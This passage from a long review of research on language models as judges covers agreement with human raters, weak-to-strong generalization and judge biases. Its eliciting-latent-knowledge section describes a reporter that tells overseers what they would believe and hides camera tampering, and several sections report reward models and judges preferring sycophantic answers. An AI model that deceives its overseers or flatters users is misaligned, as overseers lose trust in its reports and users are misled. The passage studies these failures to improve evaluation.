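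For a fair comparison, Mukherjee and colleagues held out one person and compared both that person and each judge with the average of the other two people. On task quality, the held-out person was still slightly closer to that average than the judges were, although the best single judge did slightly better than the held-out person. No judge did better than that person on the other two rubrics.

#### Averaging several judges

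Averaging judges also cancels their individual quirks, but Mukherjee and colleagues found that combined judges converge on the standard the judges share, not the human one. This can happen even while correlations with people improve. By the same formula, averaging five judges' scores on language should raise their correlation with a person from 0.207 to about 0.30. Averaging an unlimited number of similar judges would raise it to 0.35, almost exactly the correlation between two people.

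This compares an average with no random noise to a single noisy person, so the apparent parity is misleading. The average of an unlimited number of people would correlate with a single person at about 0.60. With all the noise averaged out on both sides, the judges' shared opinion would still correlate with the people's shared opinion at only about 0.58, a difference that adding judges can't remove.

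In another part of the study, 14 judges chose between pairs of answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Their average kappa was 0.445 with one another and 0.128 with people. This gap is even wider, but the data combine the people's verdicts into a single reference, so there is no way to tell how often those people would have agreed with each other.

### Exaggerated scores

A judge can also agree with people about which answer is better but disagree about how good the answers are. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 questions based on cases they knew, such as a decision about staff in Germany that must involve the works council. Six models answered each question. Two experts then ranked the six answers, scored them on a rubric and checked them against a list of requirements. DeepSeek V4 Pro did the same for the whole set.

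The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.34 between two experts' preference rankings and 0.47 between DeepSeek's ranking and an expert's. On the checklists, the figures were 0.43 and 0.51. DeepSeek therefore agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other.

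Arnal and colleagues call this an artefact of exaggerated scores. On the five-point rubric, DeepSeek gave the best model, Claude Fable 5, an average of 4.54, while the experts gave it 4.14. DeepSeek gave the worst, Mistral Large, 2.72, while the experts gave it 3.04. They argue that spreading the models further apart produces a stronger correlation, but they didn't test this explanation separately. It can't be complete, because tau depends only on the order of the answers, and stretching the scale alone wouldn't change that order. Exaggeration could raise tau if it also made the judge's rankings more regular, for example by breaking near-ties in favour of the model that usually wins.

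The majority-verdict calculation offers a simpler explanation. If two people's rankings have a tau of 0.34, a judge that always gave the typical order could reach √0.34, or about 0.58, which is well above DeepSeek's 0.47. Arnal and colleagues reject the idea that such a judge represents the average person better than a single evaluator does, but it may well do so in how it orders the answers.

Their case is stronger for the scores. GPT-5.5's answers met 58.4% of the requirements on average by the experts' grading and 51.1% by DeepSeek's. For Mistral Large, the averages were 37.8% and 27.2%. The experts' and DeepSeek's scores ranked all six models in the same order, so either set would have been enough to pick the best model. But the two sets could have led to different decisions about whether a model was good enough for the work.

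### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

The alternative annotator test avoids some of these problems by giving the judge and the people the same target. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend having at least three people label 50 to 100 items. The test then leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model agree with the remaining people. A tie on an item counts for both.

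The model wins against the left-out person if it does as well as that person, within a set allowance, and the result is statistically significant. It passes if it wins against at least half of the people. The allowance exists because models are cheaper than people. It ranges from 10 percentage points for crowd workers to 20 for experts, whose time costs more.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was a sample from the MT-Bench data behind the original claim of parity. GPT-4o, a later model than the GPT-4 used in the original experiment, did at least as well as the left-out person on 77% of the comparisons, but it didn't win against any of the three people. The sample had only 120 comparisons with about two human verdicts each, and a small sample makes it hard for a model to pass even if it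 is as good as a person, so the failure isn't strong evidence that GPT-4o judged worse than they did. But it shows that the best-known evidence for parity is weaker than it looks from the percentages.

For their test, Calderon and colleagues still assume that a group's labels approximate the correct ones, and they recommend using experts to make this more likely. They also prove that when the labels are categories, the best possible judge by the test's measure returns the majority vote on every item. Such a judge would repeat every mistake that most of the group makes.

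In the 1,000-pair example, with three people labelling each pair, the judge that follows people everywhere would beat the left-out person on 40 more pairs than it loses. The judge that catches all 100 flaws would lose on 34 more pairs than it wins. It would still pass, because the crowd-worker allowance equals 100 pairs, but it would look like the worse judge. If 200 of the pairs were flawed, a judge that caught every flaw would lose on 109 more pairs than it won and fail, while the one that follows people everywhere would still pass.

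#### Newer results

The original test needs the same people to label all the items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version that works even if each item has different raters. It replaces one of three human labels for each item, chosen at random, with the model's label and measures how much agreement falls across all the items. By default, a model passes if disagreement rises by no more than a tenth.

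Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. In 49 of those 71, replacing a person with the model raised agreement above the level among people. The researchers think this suggests that the model is a better choice than another person from the same pool. That may be true, but a judge that merely gave the typical verdict more often than people do would also raise agreement. The researchers acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that a model shares with the human raters.

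One of the datasets does have known correct answers. It consists of small photographs, and people identified 94% of them correctly on average. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that agreement can identify accurate judges when people are nearly always right. It is much weaker evidence about citations that people don't look up, where most of the group may be wrong. Researchers need tests against reference labels to find out which situation they are in.

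### Matters of taste

The usual defence of agreement is that, for many questions people put to chatbots, there is nothing else to measure. If most readers prefer a lively travel post about Hawaii to a plain one, a judge that picks the plain one has failed to predict what readers like. Omar and colleagues take this view of response quality in general, saying that human judgment defines the correct label.

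For matters of taste, this seems right. The 1,000-pair example requires 100 answers that people prefer even though they are worse. If "better" means "what people prefer", there are no such answers, and a developer should want a judge that always gives the typical verdict.

But this defence fails when a preference depends on a false belief. Suppose the lively post recommends swimming at a beach that has dangerous currents. A reader who prefers that post because she thinks its advice is sound would probably change her mind if she knew about them. Her original verdict was partly a mistake about the beach, and a judge that agrees with it has made the same mistake. If she still preferred the post after learning the truth, perhaps because she only wanted something pleasant to read, her preference would be a matter of taste.

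Agreement with people who know the relevant facts is a reasonable standard, and a defender of agreement could argue that it still makes human judgment the target. But an ordinary agreement rate doesn't measure this, because raters often don't know those facts.

Even when taste is the only issue, someone has to decide whose taste counts. Calderon and colleagues note that in labelling hate speech, often only one rater, frequently from an underrepresented group, recognises that a message is offensive. A majority vote discards that rater's label. Omar and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in a dataset on whether chatbot conversations were safe. When the researchers treated all 123 raters as one group, four models passed their test, but only one passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three all failed narrowly among Latinx raters. With so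 many separate tests, some failures could be due to chance, but the result for the whole group did not reveal them.

Professional work is judged partly on taste and partly on requirements that don't depend on taste. Two experts may reasonably disagree about the tone of a proposal to German staff, but if the law requires consulting the works council, a proposal that omits this step is defective no matter how many readers like it. A high agreement rate can't show whether the raters agreed about the tone or all missed the omission.

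## How a judge comes to miss what people miss

Suppose a model judge and human raters both prefer a medical answer that cites a nonexistent clinical trial. The judge may have learned the mistake from human verdicts, or its developers may have chosen it because it agreed with people. Like the raters, it may have had no way to look up the trial. Both may also have taken the citation as a sign that the answer was trustworthy. These causes call for different remedies, and more than one can affect the same judge.

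### Learning from mistaken verdicts

Suppose that a share s of raters prefer answer A in some kind of pair, and a reward model predicts that a rater will do so with probability p. The usual training penalty, averaged over the raters, is

−s ln p − (1 − s) ln(1 − p)

The penalty is smallest at p = s, the only point where its slope is zero. So the best-fitting model predicts the share of raters who chose A, whether or not they were right.

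Two sets of verdicts with the same accuracy can produce very different judges. Suppose that 80% of the verdicts in each set are correct. In the first set, every verdict has a 20% chance of being a random slip. The model learns to predict a 0.8 probability that raters choose the better answer, which puts that answer's reward about 1.4 above the other's. The gap would be wider without the slips, but the model still ranks every pair correctly. In the second set, raters always choose the better answer except on the 20% of pairs where the worse answer has an invented citation, when they always choose the worse one. If the model can tell which pairs these are, it learns to make the same mistake and ranks only 80% of pairs correctly. More verdicts would make the model more confident in both cases.

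Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) saw this happen in an experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained simple classifiers on the features that a language model computes for a set of science questions. The supervisor classifier could use only some of the features, and its predictions became the labels for a student classifier that could use all of them. The student could copy the supervisor's mistakes exactly, and ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor. The researchers then flipped some of the correct labels at random until the set was only as accurate as the supervisor's labels. A student trained on this set became substantially more accurate than its labels.

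In a third version, the researchers randomly flipped some of a supervisor's predictions. The student came close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips, which suggests that it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. A reward model fitted to crowd workers' verdicts also learns from labels with both kinds of error, so it probably keeps the systematic ones too.

### Predicting the rater instead of reporting the facts

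A large model may have information that the raters lacked, though. For example, it may have learned enough from medical literature to tell that a trial is invented. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why training a model on human answers might not get it to reveal such information.

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each action it could take. A second component, the reporter, answers questions about the outcome, such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter by watching videos and supplying the answers. A thief might tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond after it is gone. If the system predicted this video correctly, it must have represented the tampering somewhere, because the tampering produced the picture.

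Training could produce two kinds of reporter. A direct translator puts the system's information about the vault into human terms and reports that the diamond has gone. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that the diamond is safe. Both give the same answer wherever people can tell what happened, so the training data can't favour the translator. When people are wrong, the simulator fits the data better because it reproduces their mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly set human mistakes aside, since the problem arises even without them. Preference feedback contains such mistakes from the start, and they push training further towards the simulator.

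A judge that worked like the human simulator would predict raters better as it became more capable. Its agreement rate would rise, but the information that the trial is invented would still not affect its verdicts.

It is an open question whether a translator or a simulator is easier to learn. The system has already worked out what happened in the vault, so reporting that result may be the most natural way to answer. But a translator has to cover the system's whole picture of the world, and as that picture becomes more detailed, working out what a person would think may take less computation. Attempts to rule out the simulator have had problems. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* would reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a simulator's answers depend only on the video. A bad reporter could defeat this by using the system's internal state as a source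 of random numbers to choose among stories that fit what the camera shows.

Christiano and colleagues count a training method as a failure if they can describe any plausible case in which it goes wrong. Their argument therefore shows that a judge could turn out to be a human simulator, but not how likely this is.

### Students that outgrow their supervisors

Burns and colleagues had this argument in mind when they measured how far a strong model copies a weaker one's mistakes. A small model played the part of the human raters. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do at best. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

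(student − supervisor) / (best case − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the best case 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

When GPT-4 learned 22 language tasks from the labels of a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two. Larger models trained this way also copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although the training pushed all of them to match its labels. These results are evidence that a capable judge need not end up with its raters' mistakes.

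Students did much worse on the task closest to judging, which used the data behind ChatGPT's reward models. Burns and colleagues found that students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task and almost never more than 20%. The "correct" labels were human verdicts, so a student that recovered the whole gap would have matched people, including their blind spots. This part of the experiment therefore couldn't show a model overcoming human mistakes.

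A large model may also copy human mistakes more readily than those of a small model. The large students seem to have had trouble fitting the small models' errors, but language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which prepares them well to predict what people will say. To see what happens when copying is easy, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's opinion to every prompt, either "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect". The average share recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%.

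That test is extreme, because a judge's prompt doesn't normally include the rater's verdict. The judge has to infer what the rater would think, and how easily it can do so probably varies from flaw to flaw. Raters' preference for answers with references is easy to learn, but a habit that depends on what a particular group of raters happened to study is harder.

Burns and colleagues also changed the training to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. So the student often had the right answer, but ordinary training hadn't brought it out. The method relies on the student being right where its supervisor is wrong. If both believed the invented trial was real, added confidence would entrench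 the error. The method also helped far less when the supervisor's opinion was in the prompt, raising the share recovered only to about 5%.

#### What later work adds

Later research has mostly confirmed that systematic errors set the limit. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves within its own mathematical framework that training briefly on a weak supervisor's labels doesn't lead to the correct answer, even with unlimited data.

 

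*Trust Functions* (2026) reviews the theory since then and reports the same pattern. Models trained on a weak supervisor's labels still perform worse than models trained on correct labels, partly because they inherit the supervisor's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets them correct those mistakes.

Other papers look at when a student can outperform its supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stresses the importance of checking whether the strong model can already answer correctly. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. It also warns against training so long that the student fits the supervisor's errors. A developer who pushes a judge towards ever higher agreement with its raters gives up room for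 the judge to outperform them.

Using several supervisors can help if their mistakes differ. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), a student that learned from several weak models typically gave the most weight to the best one, without any information about which one that was. The method first trains the student only on examples where all the supervisors agree, which is sensible when their errors are independent. But if the supervisors share a blind spot, some of those examples will contain the shared mistake.

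### Choosing the judge that agrees

A judge can also acquire human blind spots without being trained on human verdicts. Developers often try several prompts, rubrics or models, compare each one's verdicts with a set of human verdicts, and keep the one that agrees best. When most people miss a flaw, any judge that catches it gets a lower agreement score, as in the example of the 1,000 pairs.

A developer would look through the cases where her judge and the raters disagree. Without reference labels, a fabrication that the judge caught and the raters missed looks like another mistake by the judge. If she then tells the judge to be less strict about sources, she writes the raters' blind spot into its instructions. Adjusting the rules to fit people's own reading, as Huang and colleagues did, works well as long as those people haven't overlooked anything.

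Burns and colleagues measured how much such a choice can reduce performance. Their student models often improved at first and then got worse as they began to fit the supervisor's errors, so it mattered when training stopped. On the language tasks, choosing the stopping point by agreement with the supervisor's labels recovered about 10 percentage points less of the performance gap than choosing it by agreement with the correct labels. The correct-label figure may be slightly too high, because it is the best of many noisy measurements. The researchers were choosing between stages of one training run, but a developer choosing between prompts or models faces the same difficulty, because the labels she selects by contain the errors she wants to avoid.

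A rubric's wording can favour a human weakness even when no human verdicts are involved. At Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for values that sound good but might lead a judge to reward sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with the user when the situation calls for correction. They picked 20 values from a list of 3,602, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and trained a small model on verdicts from rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed them. After 1,000 training steps, the emphasised versions led to inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often. The effect was small even though the researchers had deliberately searched for bad cases, and among values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement while others reduced it. A developer who asks for supportive answers is unlikely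 to ruin her judge, but she may make it slightly more lenient towards errors that people also forgive.

Selection is less precise than training because the developer can only choose among the available judges. It is also easier to correct, because she can check the facts in a sample of disagreements between the judge and human raters before deciding who was wrong.

### Judging from the same text

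Even a judge developed without human verdicts could miss that the trial was invented, because it reads the same text as the raters. The answer would be worded the same whether or not the trial took place, so a rater who relies on the text alone must give the same verdict in both cases, however careful or intelligent she is.

When two answers seem equally good, knowledge from outside the text can help a judge choose between them, and a model judge often remembers more than a crowd worker does. That knowledge helps less with obscure or recent facts, or with a program that reads well but fails when run. Business advice can be even harder to judge, since nobody may know for months whether it worked.

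The tampered camera in the vault is an example of this problem. Christiano and colleagues think adding more cameras and asking people to watch more closely are both worth doing, but they don't want to rely on these measures because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool every sensor. The outlook is better for today's judges, because a search tool can settle whether a trial exists and a test run can show whether a program works, although no tool can supply an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

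Raters are also limited to the evidence they can get. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers to mark factual errors in chatbot answers and told them to check the facts on Wikipedia or Google. The workers marked errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers, while the researchers found errors in 20.3% of a sample they checked themselves. Workers earned 60 pence per pair of answers and typically made a little over £13 an hour, which implies that they spent less than three minutes checking each pair for factual errors and several other kinds of error.

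### Confident answers

A rater who can't check everything has to rely on what is easy to see. Long, confident, well-organised answers with references are often better, so these features are a useful guide to quality until a model can produce them in answers that are no better.

Hosking and colleagues tested one of these cues directly. They gave several models hidden instructions to answer either in a cautious, uncertain way or with authority and persuasion. The table shows the share of answers in which crowd workers and the researchers found an error. It excludes refusals.

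| How the model answered | Factual errors, crowd workers | Factual errors, researchers | Misstates the request, crowd workers | Misstates the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Without special instructions | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| With authority | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The researchers found the most factual errors in the authoritative answers, while the crowd found the fewest there. Even generously assuming that every error the crowd marked was real, the crowd caught more than half of the errors in the cautious answers but less than a tenth of those in the authoritative ones. The researchers' percentages are rough because they checked only 300 answers for each kind of error, spread over five sets of instructions. They also weren't independent judges of their own hypothesis. Still, the difference in the share of errors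 the crowd missed is very large.

Separate groups of people scored assertiveness and overall quality, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that tone drives the quality scores, because better answers may deserve more confidence. But a reward model fitted to such scores can't distinguish between these explanations. It would learn that assertiveness predicts approval, but not that it also hides mistakes.

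Hosking and colleagues tested only people, using answers from 2023 models such as Llama 2. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists similar weaknesses that earlier research found in model judges, including biases towards longer answers, certain emotional tones, appeals to authority and attractive presentation. *AlpacaFarm*'s simulated raters, like people, favoured longer answers and lists. People and judges evidently respond to some of the same cues, but that alone doesn't show that the cues mislead them about the same answers.

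### Agreeable answers

A more direct comparison of people and a model requires giving both the same mistakes to find. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) did this with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. One response corrects the user and explains why, while another, the sycophantic response, agrees convincingly. The model tested was the preference model, also called a reward model, that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and model judgments of harmlessness.

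The preference model usually chose the correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the sycophantic response 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, it preferred the sycophantic response in 95% of all cases. Some preference for the fuller response is reasonable, since an explanation is a merit, but a judge that almost always ranks a well-argued falsehood above an unexplained truth is giving truth very little weight.

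Five crowd workers also judged each pair of a sycophantic response and an explained correction. They had no internet access, and they had no opinion of their own to defend because they weren't the users who held the misconception. They too tended to choose the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues had defined difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true, so people did worse on the groups of misconceptions that the model rated more likely to be true, which is consistent with a shared blind spot.

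The researchers generated 4,096 sycophantic responses to each misconception and kept the one that another preference model scored highest, so both people and the model faced unusually persuasive falsehoods. The result shows that a good enough argument can mislead both, but it is weaker evidence of how often ordinary answers do.

Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The same preference model then selected truthful responses more often, so it evidently had some information about what was true that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect. This fits a human simulator that predicts what a particular user would like, and predicts that most users care less about truth than one who has just asked for it. The result could also mean that the request made the model favour anything that sounds like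 a correction.

#### Newer data and newer models

Sharma and colleagues also studied where the preference for agreement comes from. They used 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a set of human verdicts collected by Anthropic. GPT-4 described each pair in terms of 23 features, and the researchers then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

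Bhattacharjee and colleagues returned to this question in 2026 with more data. To separate justified agreement from flattery, they had Gemini 3 Flash Preview grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the more agreeable response was preferred than the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
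|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, since people like being told they are right when they are. The bottom row is more worrying. Visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly preferred agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships, while the raters behind Community Alignment, who came from five countries, slightly preferred the opposite. The preferences a judge learns therefore depend on whose verdicts it is trained on and what the developers asked those people to do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even justified agreement could teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

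These figures depend on a model judge's labels of which claims are valid. The researchers compared those labels with their own on 299 examples and found 92% agreement. If Gemini and the researchers both judged a false claim to be valid, the study would count agreeing with that claim as appropriate.

Human verdicts may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models at each stage of training for giving in to pushback, echoing opinions and validating users too readily. After training on example responses but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy in Claude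 2 before reinforcement learning began.

Yang and colleagues studied models with at most 8 billion parameters and measured how the models answer users, not how they judge other models' answers. Neither 2026 study repeats the test in which people and a preference model judge the same misconceptions, so the evidence from that comparison is still limited to Claude 2. But if the tendency to agree is already present in a model that was never trained on preference verdicts, a developer can't remove it from a judge just by discarding the human verdicts.

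## Errors that model judges add

Model judges also make mistakes that people make much less often or not at all. Some only add noise, as when a judge picks an answer because it comes first and the order is random. Others make the judge favour a particular kind of answer, and if those answers share a flaw, the judge's preference hides it.

### Position bias

To measure position bias, researchers show a judge the same two answers in both orders and count how often its choice stays the same. Zheng and colleagues made this test hard by using very similar answers. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question in MT-Bench twice, which gave 80 pairs. GPT-4 kept its verdict after the swap on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the verdicts that changed had favoured whichever answer came first.

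Claude-v1 evidently favoured the name "Assistant A" as well as the answer shown first. The prompt attributed the two answers to Assistant A and Assistant B. When the researchers renamed the assistants, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2%, and its remaining bias was mostly towards the second answer.

Newer but rough figures on position bias come from Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They had 20 models choose between answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as almost equal, and showed each pair in both orders. They report how often a judge chose one designated answer both times. Since either answer could be the designated one, doubling that rate estimates how often the judge chose the same answer in both orders. The result is about 87% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, a large model from the Chinese company Meituan, 84% for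 Claude Sonnet 4.5, 67% for Grok-4-Fast and only 16% for the small Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing at random would give 50%, so Llama-3.1-8B was choosing mainly by position.

These figures aren't strictly comparable with those from 2023, when the judges saw different pairs and could declare a tie. But position bias has clearly not disappeared, and it is worst in some of the small models that are cheapest to run as judges.

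Its cost is easy to work out. Suppose a judge goes by position on a share b of pairs and by content on the rest, where it picks the better answer with probability a. If the order is random, its overall chance of picking the better answer is

(1 − b)a + b/2 = 1/2 + (1 − b)(a − 1/2)

If b is 0.35, the share of verdicts that GPT-4 changed, the judge loses 35% of its advantage over a coin toss. A developer would then need about 2.4 times as many verdicts (1/0.65²) to tell two closely matched models apart. But the better answer still comes out ahead, whatever makes it better, so position bias is a milder problem than a preference for a certain kind of content.

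Position bias is also easy to detect, because swapping the answers reveals it without any reference label. Zheng and colleagues judged each pair in both orders and treated a changed verdict as a tie, which doubles the cost of judging. They also tried adding three worked examples to GPT-4's prompt. This raised its consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but the longer prompts cost four times as much, and the researchers warned that a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Scoring each answer separately avoids the problem of order.

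Position bias can distort results if nobody randomises the order of the answers. If a script always puts the new model's answer first, a judge that favours the first answer will make the new model look better than it is. The bias affects close pairs the most, such as two answers that differ only in one small flaw. If the judge's verdict changes when the order is swapped, the pair is scored as a tie even though one answer is better.

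### Padding and wrong answers

Randomizing the order of the answers doesn't reduce verbosity bias, the preference for longer answers, because a long answer is long in either position. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original, so that each answer covered every item twice. GPT-4 preferred the padded answer in 2 of the 23 cases (8.7%), while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred it in 21 (91.3%). All three correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical.

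A jury of these three judges would have failed on at least 19 of the 23 answers, because the two weaker judges each failed on 21 and would have outvoted GPT-4 whenever both failed. The percentages come from a small sample and from models that developers no longer use, so they don't describe current judges.

Judges' bias toward longer answers is usually corrected statistically. AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 questions for comparing models automatically, adjusts its results to reduce the effect of length. This makes the ranking of models fairer, but it doesn't help the judge detect repetition in a particular answer. A model that pads its answers would still benefit wherever a developer uses the judge's verdicts without the adjustment.

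Judges may also accept wrong answers. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge answers by LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of the 20 trials. This fell to 6 when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference answer. Lack of ability can't explain all of these failures, because in one case GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it.

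The best recent judges still make such mistakes on simple checks. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether answers followed instructions that a short program can verify, such as a ban on commas. GPT-5 was right 91% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 84%. When judging whether a piece of code would pass a given test, GPT-5 was right 97% of the time and Claude 95%, while the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 was right only 46% of the time.

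The remedy is to use a program to check any requirement that a program can check, and to show the judge the reference answer when that is all there is. Otherwise these errors hide failures, because a wrong answer that the judge accepts looks the same in the data as a right one.

### Preferring one's own answers

Self-preference is a bigger problem than position bias because it favours particular content. It also matters more when the judge and the policy are related, and in DeepSeek's current method they are the same network.

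Early evidence on whether model judges favour their own answers was unclear. In the MT-Bench experiment, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to tell whether the bias existed.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, then each compared its own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. The judge had to pick the better summary in one kind of test and the one it had written in another. Without special training, GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time.

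Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both were right more than 90% of the time, and the better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them. Models trained instead on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same linear relationship. The researchers caution that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

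The researchers also labeled the summaries with authors' names. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the summary labeled with its own name, even when the researchers had swapped the names. The labels had no clear effect on the other set, or with Llama 2.

#### Recognition or familiarity

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it, because it may write the kind of text that it rates highly. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) tested a version of this idea using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a given model. Nearly all the judges gave better verdicts to answers with lower perplexity, whether or not they had written one of the two answers being compared. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, so a preference for familiar wording would look like self-preference.

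Familiarity probably isn't the only cause of judges' odd preferences. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter judge compared answers in English and Chinese. Its preferences correlated at only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in perplexity. Even when that difference was the same, the judge chose an English answer more readily if the alternative was in Chinese than if it was also in English.

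Labels saying who produced a piece of work can also bias a judge's scores. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges score selections instead of generated text, so that writing style couldn't reveal who had made them. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, they no longer favoured their own and even showed a small bias against them. When the researchers labelled selections of matched quality, the judges raised their scores for those labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them.

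A developer can easily hide which model wrote each answer, but this makes no difference if the judge responds to familiar wording. In that case, the judge will also favour any other model that writes in the same way.

### When the judge's own answers are better

The main objection to treating self-preference as an error is that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. To test this explanation, researchers need an independent measure of quality.

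Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions with checkable answers. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven others. Models that answered more questions correctly were also better judges, and the strongest ones were mostly justified in preferring their own answers. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in mathematics comparisons with exactly one correct answer, it was right 96.6% of the time.

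When Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the other was correct, it still preferred its own 86% of the time. A judge can do this even if most of its preferences for its own answers are correct, because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs with one correct answer, the judge's own answer is correct in 960, and it prefers that answer in 950 of them. If it also prefers its own answer in 34 of the other 40 pairs, more than 96% of its preferences for itself are correct, yet it chooses the wrong answer in 85% of the pairs where its own is wrong. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but they were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

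#### Comparing with someone else's mistake

A judge may pick its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favours the replacement just as much, its error does not depend on who wrote the answer.

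In reruns of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this control, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured other models' inferior news summaries over their own inferior ones, although Panickssery and colleagues had found self-preference on the same kind of task.

Some larger models still showed a clear bias toward their own wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62% of its vote on average, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers. For Llama-3.3-70B, the averages were 65% and about 42%. The comparisons used only 50 questions that Qwen had got wrong and 58 that Llama had got wrong, but both differences were statistically significant.

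The control shows that researchers had overestimated favouritism. Missed failures remain a concern, because a wrong answer that wins the comparison goes undetected whether the judge favoured the model that wrote it or couldn't tell that it was wrong. Even a judge without any favouritism is a poor choice for grading its own model, because every mistake it has to find is on a question that it got wrong itself, where its knowledge is weakest. An unrelated model will make at least some of its mistakes on questions that the judge can answer.

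#### The 20-model study

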